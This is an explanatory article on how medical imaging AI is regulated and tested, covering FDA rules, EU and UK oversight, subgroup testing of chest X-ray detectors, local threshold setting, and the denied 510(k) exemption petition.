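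The rules are similar across types of imaging software. eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* gives the June 2026 version of the rule for software that rates lesions. The maker must show that the device improves doctors' performance in the patients it is intended for. The test set must contain enough cases from important groups, such as patients who also have another disease, to estimate performance in each group. The label must describe situations in which the device may fail. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) restates the testing requirement for software that marks abnormalities, including lung nodules on X-rays. The labelling requirement also applies to this software, according to FindLaw's *Medical image analyzer*, and to triage software, according to the text published by GovInfo.

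Lung cancer patients with a collapsed lobe could reasonably count as an important group, but the rules leave that decision to the maker and the FDA's reviewers. They also set no minimum number of cases. Because the requirement covers only the patients a device is intended for, a maker can avoid testing a difficult group by excluding it from the intended use. The US clearance for Samsung's software excludes patients with lung lesions other than nodules, so Samsung did not have to show how the software performs on masses.

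The FDA's 2022 final guidance makes nonbinding recommendations. According to RegDesk's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices*, one study design it lists is a stress test on the most challenging cases. The Digital Medicine Society writes in a summary that the FDA encourages device makers to include such cases as long as they don't bias the results. A maker can include them without biasing the main results by reporting them separately.

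FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is more specific, but it is still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. In the draft, the FDA recommends taking test cases from different sites than the training cases and suggests using at least three US sites in different regions. Chest-CAD's main test would not have met the first recommendation, because it used 12 of the sites that had supplied its training data.

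The draft also says that good results in some subgroups can mask poor results in others, and it recommends reporting results separately by age, sex, race, ethnicity, disease, hospital and equipment. But unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" of patients in it, which may be too few for a statistically reliable result. A manufacturer could follow this advice by testing a detector on ten cases of a collapsed lobe, but a detector that got all ten right could still miss 26% of such cases.

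The draft's advice on rare presentations has a similar gap. If the training data included only a few such patients, the FDA suggests saying so on the label, so that users know this when the model flags the rare diagnosis. But when the model misses a tumour behind a collapsed lobe, it flags nothing, so the doctor has no reason to check the label.

| US document | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
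|---|---|---|
| Rules for marking, rating and triage software | Binding | Test cases from important groups, and a label that describes likely failures |
| *Clinical Performance Assessment* | Final guidance, not binding | Tests of doctors using software that marks abnormalities |
| *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* | Draft guidance | Test sites, subgroups, known limitations and monitoring |
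| *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* | Final guidance, not binding | Changes to a device that the FDA authorises in advance |
| Discussion paper on generative AI | Neither draft nor final guidance | Possible ways to test devices that use generative AI |

In August, the FDA (2026) released a discussion paper that is relevant to vision-language models. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers it impractical to test every input a generative AI device might receive. It is instead considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. The device would first be tested broadly on clinical knowledge and safe behaviour, and the maker would then confirm its performance under realistic conditions.

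### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, most diagnostic software needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. An independent organisation, called a notified body, reviews the maker's evidence that the device is safe and works for its stated purpose. The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for representative test data and human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. The Act's requirements did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. Neither law lists medical conditions on which a maker must test its device.

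The UK also accepts CE-marked devices. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, controls which products companies can sell, while NICE advises the health service on whether to use them. NICE can decide against recommending a product for routine use even if it is allowed on the market. For example, its committee recommended chest X-ray software only for research. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October 2026 UK and US regulators were still discussing how to regulate generative AI.

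### A radiology college's list as a test specification

The ACR's use case for a pneumothorax detector is much more specific than any of these rules. It describes two patients, a 25-year-old after a car accident and a 70-year-old in intensive care, and lists the conditions a detector will encounter. The table compares that list with the subgroups in the FDA's draft guidance. The last column is an interpretation, because the draft describes the subgroups only in general terms.

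| Item in the ACR's list | Would a maker's summary that follows the FDA's draft cover it? |
|---|---|
| Age and sex | Yes |
| Patient upright, semi-upright or lying flat | Probably, as a difference in how the image was taken |
| Complete or partial collapse | Probably, as severity of disease |
| Tension pneumothorax | Probably, as severity of disease |
| Pneumonia, emphysema and other lung disease | Possibly, as an accompanying disease |
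| Chest trauma, such as broken ribs or a bruised lung | Possibly, as an accompanying condition |
| Chest tube in place, newly placed or removed | Only if the maker thinks of it as a source of error |
| Skin folds | Only if the maker thinks of them as a source of error |

A summary is most likely to leave out the last two items, and both have caused errors in tests. CheXNet relied on chest drains, and all four tools in the Danish comparison misclassified a skin fold as a pneumothorax.

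A summary may also combine all these patients in one figure. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* lists the test results for BriefCase, an FDA-cleared pneumothorax triage device. It had a sensitivity of 94.2% on 139 X-rays with a pneumothorax and a specificity of 90.8% on 480 without one. It therefore missed eight cases, but these figures don't show whether the eight had anything in common, such as the patient lying flat without a drain.

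Nobody could test every combination on the list. Two degrees of collapse, three positions and four tube histories (none, in place, newly placed or removed) already make 24 combinations. The 139 cases would give about six per combination, and having 60 per combination would require 1,440 cases. A hospital can instead test each item separately and add the few combinations it is most concerned about.

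The ACR also specifies that, after the detector gives its result, patients who may have a pneumothorax but have no chest tube should go ahead of those with a tube. A hospital can test this by sending pairs of X-rays through the system, one with a chest tube and one without, and checking their order in the queue. CheXNet's scores would often put the X-ray with the tube first.

The use case leaves the hospital to set pass marks and minimum numbers of cases, and to decide who reads an X-ray, and how soon, when the detector returns "undetermined". "Collapse" here means a lung that has shrunk because of a pneumothorax. The list doesn't include lobar collapse or tumours, so a hospital buying a cancer detector needs a different list.

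### What a hospital can check before the first patient

Clearance doesn't mean products perform equally well, so independent comparisons are a good starting point. *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* (Carey, 2025) describes a test of nine tools on 394 chest X-rays. Two radiologists set the reference standard, and a third settled their disagreements. Accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 93.9% and sensitivity from 54.3% to 92.5%, so the least sensitive tool missed nearly half the pneumothoraces even though it had a CE mark.

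The seven cancer detectors tested in Sheffield varied even more. The differences also mattered in Project AIR, the Dutch comparison in which four of seven nodule detectors outperformed the average radiologist. When researchers name the products, these comparisons can help a hospital rule out weak ones. But results from another hospital's patients and machines may not apply to its own, and an overall ranking doesn't show which product handles collapsed lobes best.

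Before signing a contract, a hospital can ask the maker for the number of test cases and the results for each condition on the hospital's list. It should also ask for a description of the training patients, access to the scores, and notice of every update. Updates matter because even a model retrained on the same data can behave differently on unusual images. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can get planned changes authorised in advance, so a new version may arrive without a new clearance. The contract should give the hospital time to repeat its tests before it uses a new version.

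The hospital then needs two sets of past X-rays. A set from consecutive patients shows how often the device will raise an alert and how many of the alerts will be false. A curated set of edge cases, like Trillium's, shows how the device performs on patients who rarely appear in the consecutive set. Combining the two sets in one score would obscure both the alert rates and the performance on rare cases.

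The next step is silent running, also called shadow deployment, in which the software reads new X-rays but doctors don't see the results. The Sheffield researchers did this for eight months. Silent running can reveal faults that a test on stored images would miss, such as X-rays that never reach the software or arrive in the wrong format.

A short silent run measures workload better than it measures missed cancers. Sheffield had about 715 eligible X-rays a month, and Samsung's software flagged about 125 of them. One month would have been enough to estimate the alert rate to within about three percentage points. But only 11 or 12 of the patients X-rayed each month had cancer. If the software found seven of 11 cancers, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 31% to 89%. More likely than not, the month would include no missed cancer in a patient with a collapsed lung. The hospital might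 also have to wait months for the diagnoses.

The hospital should decide in advance what to do if the software flags a cancer that the radiologist didn't report. One option is for a second radiologist to review the disagreements soon after the first finishes each report. This keeps the software from influencing the original reading, and a patient with a missed cancer doesn't have to wait until the trial ends.

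### Thresholds set on local data

A hospital can also use its own X-rays to choose the operating threshold, if the product allows it. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* describes how researchers in Munich did this with a system not yet on sale. They estimated sensitivity at each threshold from 563 X-rays, selected to include many abnormalities and read by six radiologists. They then ran the system on 15,786 routine X-rays to count the alerts each threshold would produce. Counting alerts doesn't require a diagnosis for each X-ray, so they could use a year of the hospital's upright X-rays.

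The researchers lowered the threshold until each extra percentage point of sensitivity added more than one percentage point to the share of X-rays with an alert. They set the threshold separately for inpatients and outpatients, then had another radiologist read 200 random X-rays from each group as a check. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Finding and patients | X-rays with the finding, of 200 | Found, developer's → local threshold | False alarms, developer's → local threshold |
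|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung, outpatients | 47 | 22 → 41 | 3 → 47 |
| Fluid around the lung, inpatients | 93 | 71 → 87 | 12 → 36 |
| Nodules, outpatients | 16 | 13 → 15 | 41 → 124 |
| Nodules, inpatients | 11 | 10 → 10 | 60 → 34 |

The model missed more than half of the outpatients with fluid around the lung at the developer's threshold but found most of them at the local one. For nodules in inpatients, the local threshold was higher than the developer's and removed 26 false alarms without causing the model to miss any more nodules. This is promising, but only 11 inpatients had a nodule, so the higher threshold could still reduce sensitivity in a larger group.

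For nodules in outpatients, the local threshold found two more nodules and added 83 false alarms. The stopping rule helps to explain this. The share of extra alerts that are correct is:

prevalence × (extra sensitivity / extra alert rate)

When sensitivity and the alert rate rise by the same amount, the share of added alerts that are correct equals the prevalence, so those alerts are no better than picking patients at random. About 8% of the outpatients had a nodule. If the hospital wants at least one in five added alerts to be correct, it should stop adding alerts when a one-point rise in the alert rate raises sensitivity by less than 2.5 points (0.20 / 0.08).

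The researchers describe their threshold as the upper limit of what could be justified, so a hospital shouldn't adopt it automatically. In the check on outpatients, only two of the 85 extra nodule alerts (about 2%) were correct, which is worse than the rule predicts. Only three nodules were left to find, so chance could have had a large effect on this result. The results on the selected X-rays may also overstate the possible gain, because the researchers counted a nodule as present even if a reader had rated it unlikely.

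The check included only five outpatient cases of pneumothorax, too few to tell whether a lower threshold would help. The problem would be worse for collapsed lobes.

Makers often don't let users change thresholds. The Munich researchers note that hospitals using CE-marked products have to comply with European rules. In its draft guidance, the FDA recommends that the label explain when users can adjust the threshold and how to tell which setting is active. A hospital that changes the threshold should repeat its edge-case tests at the new setting.

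### Whether a supervising radiologist is enough

One argument against extensive testing is that a radiologist reads the X-ray anyway and will catch the software's errors. A consultancy relied partly on this argument in October 2025 when it petitioned the FDA on behalf of the AI company Harrison.ai. Under the proposal, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2025), a maker with one cleared device could release others of the same type without a new 510(k) application, provided it monitored them and met training and transparency requirements. The petition said that radiologists readily detect device changes that could affect safety.

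The FDA rejected this reasoning when it denied the petition on 1 April 2026 (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). The agency pointed out that the true diagnosis may become known only after the software has contributed to a wrong one. In breast screening, for example, a radiologist often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

A radiologist who catches individual errors may not notice a pattern in them. In Sheffield, Samsung's software missed about one cancer with a collapsed lung every two months. If ten radiologists shared the reading equally, each would see such a case about once every 20 months. They would be unlikely to realise that the software had a problem with collapsed lobes unless someone collected the cases.

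Studies of doctors using the software lend some support to the argument for supervision. In the four-hospital test of Samsung's software, radiologists who could see its marks found more nodules on average than either they or the software found alone. But that test included no collapsed lobes, so it couldn't show what happens when the software misses a tumour behind one.

An improvement on average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose radiologists see 1,000 cancers, 40 of them behind a collapsed lobe, and the software marks none of those 40. Its marks help radiologists find more of the other cancers, but the lack of a mark makes them less likely to suspect cancer behind a collapsed lobe.

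| Invented figures | Cancers | Found without software | Found with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a collapsed lobe | 40 | 32 (80%) | 24 (60%) |
| All others | 960 | 768 (80%) | 816 (85%) |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 840 (84%) |

The study would report a gain of four percentage points in sensitivity, even though the radiologists would miss eight collapsed lobes that they would have diagnosed without the model. If they missed all 40 collapsed lobes, overall sensitivity would still rise, to 81.6%. Hidden stratification can therefore affect the results of doctors using a model as well as those of the model itself.

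The NICE committee shared this concern, but the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. In one case, four of five readers accepted a language model's wrong diagnosis, which shows that readers can follow a wrong answer but not how often they do.

The point at which radiologists see the software's marks probably matters. If they finish their own reading first, and never withdraw a finding because the software didn't mark it, the software can't make them miss anything they would otherwise have found. Marks that are on the screen from the start can cause such misses. The FDA lists this timing among the factors that may affect performance, so a study of one arrangement is weak evidence for the other. A hospital that plans to show the marks from the start should test its own radiologists that way, including on edge cases that the software gets wrong.

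Sometimes no radiologist is present, and the alert in the ACR's use case goes to the doctor who ordered the X-ray. That doctor may be less able to recognise a skin fold or a subtle pneumothorax, so a test with radiologists would overstate how many errors doctors will catch in practice.

### Lighter or stricter requirements

The main case for lighter requirements is that delay also harms patients. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and says that AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. The company blames regulation rather than technology, and argued in its petition that US rules raise costs and limit what AI products can do without making them correspondingly safer. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns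 more mildly that poorly calibrated rules for generative AI could delay access and discourage investment.

The Sheffield results suggest how many cancers could go unreported during a delay. The most sensitive of the seven devices flagged 56 of the 72 visible cancers, and the radiologists had reported a tumour in 43. Over eight months, the device therefore flagged at least 13 cancers that the radiologists had not reported as tumours, or about 20 a year at one hospital. The real benefit would be smaller if some of the device's marks were in the wrong place, or if the radiologists' reports had already led to a CT scan for another reason.

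But the least sensitive device flagged only 15 of the 72. Patients would benefit from faster access to the best device but might not from the worst, so a hospital needs test results to tell them apart.

The Radiological Society of North America opposed the exemption, warning that it would let entirely new products, not just small changes to existing ones, reach patients without FDA review. It also noted that few such devices have been through prospective clinical trials. Most of the more than 45 comments on the petition opposed it too. The American College of Radiology (ACR) took a middle position. It asked for conditions if the FDA went ahead, including limits on which makers and devices would qualify and more openness about the products, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*.

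Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the agency's main reasons for refusing as variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. The FDA's strongest evidence was its own record of putting every application for one type of device on hold over several years, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Carey notes that many of those makers already had clearance for a similar product. A hold doesn't prove that a device is unsafe, but these holds show that a maker's earlier clearance is weak evidence of how well it has tested its next device.

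The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, so review has not stopped new products from reaching the market. This only partly answers the complaint about delay, because the count doesn't show how long makers waited or which products they never submitted. The petition's two main arguments also conflict. If radiologists are too scarce to read every X-ray promptly, they will have less time to check the software's answers.
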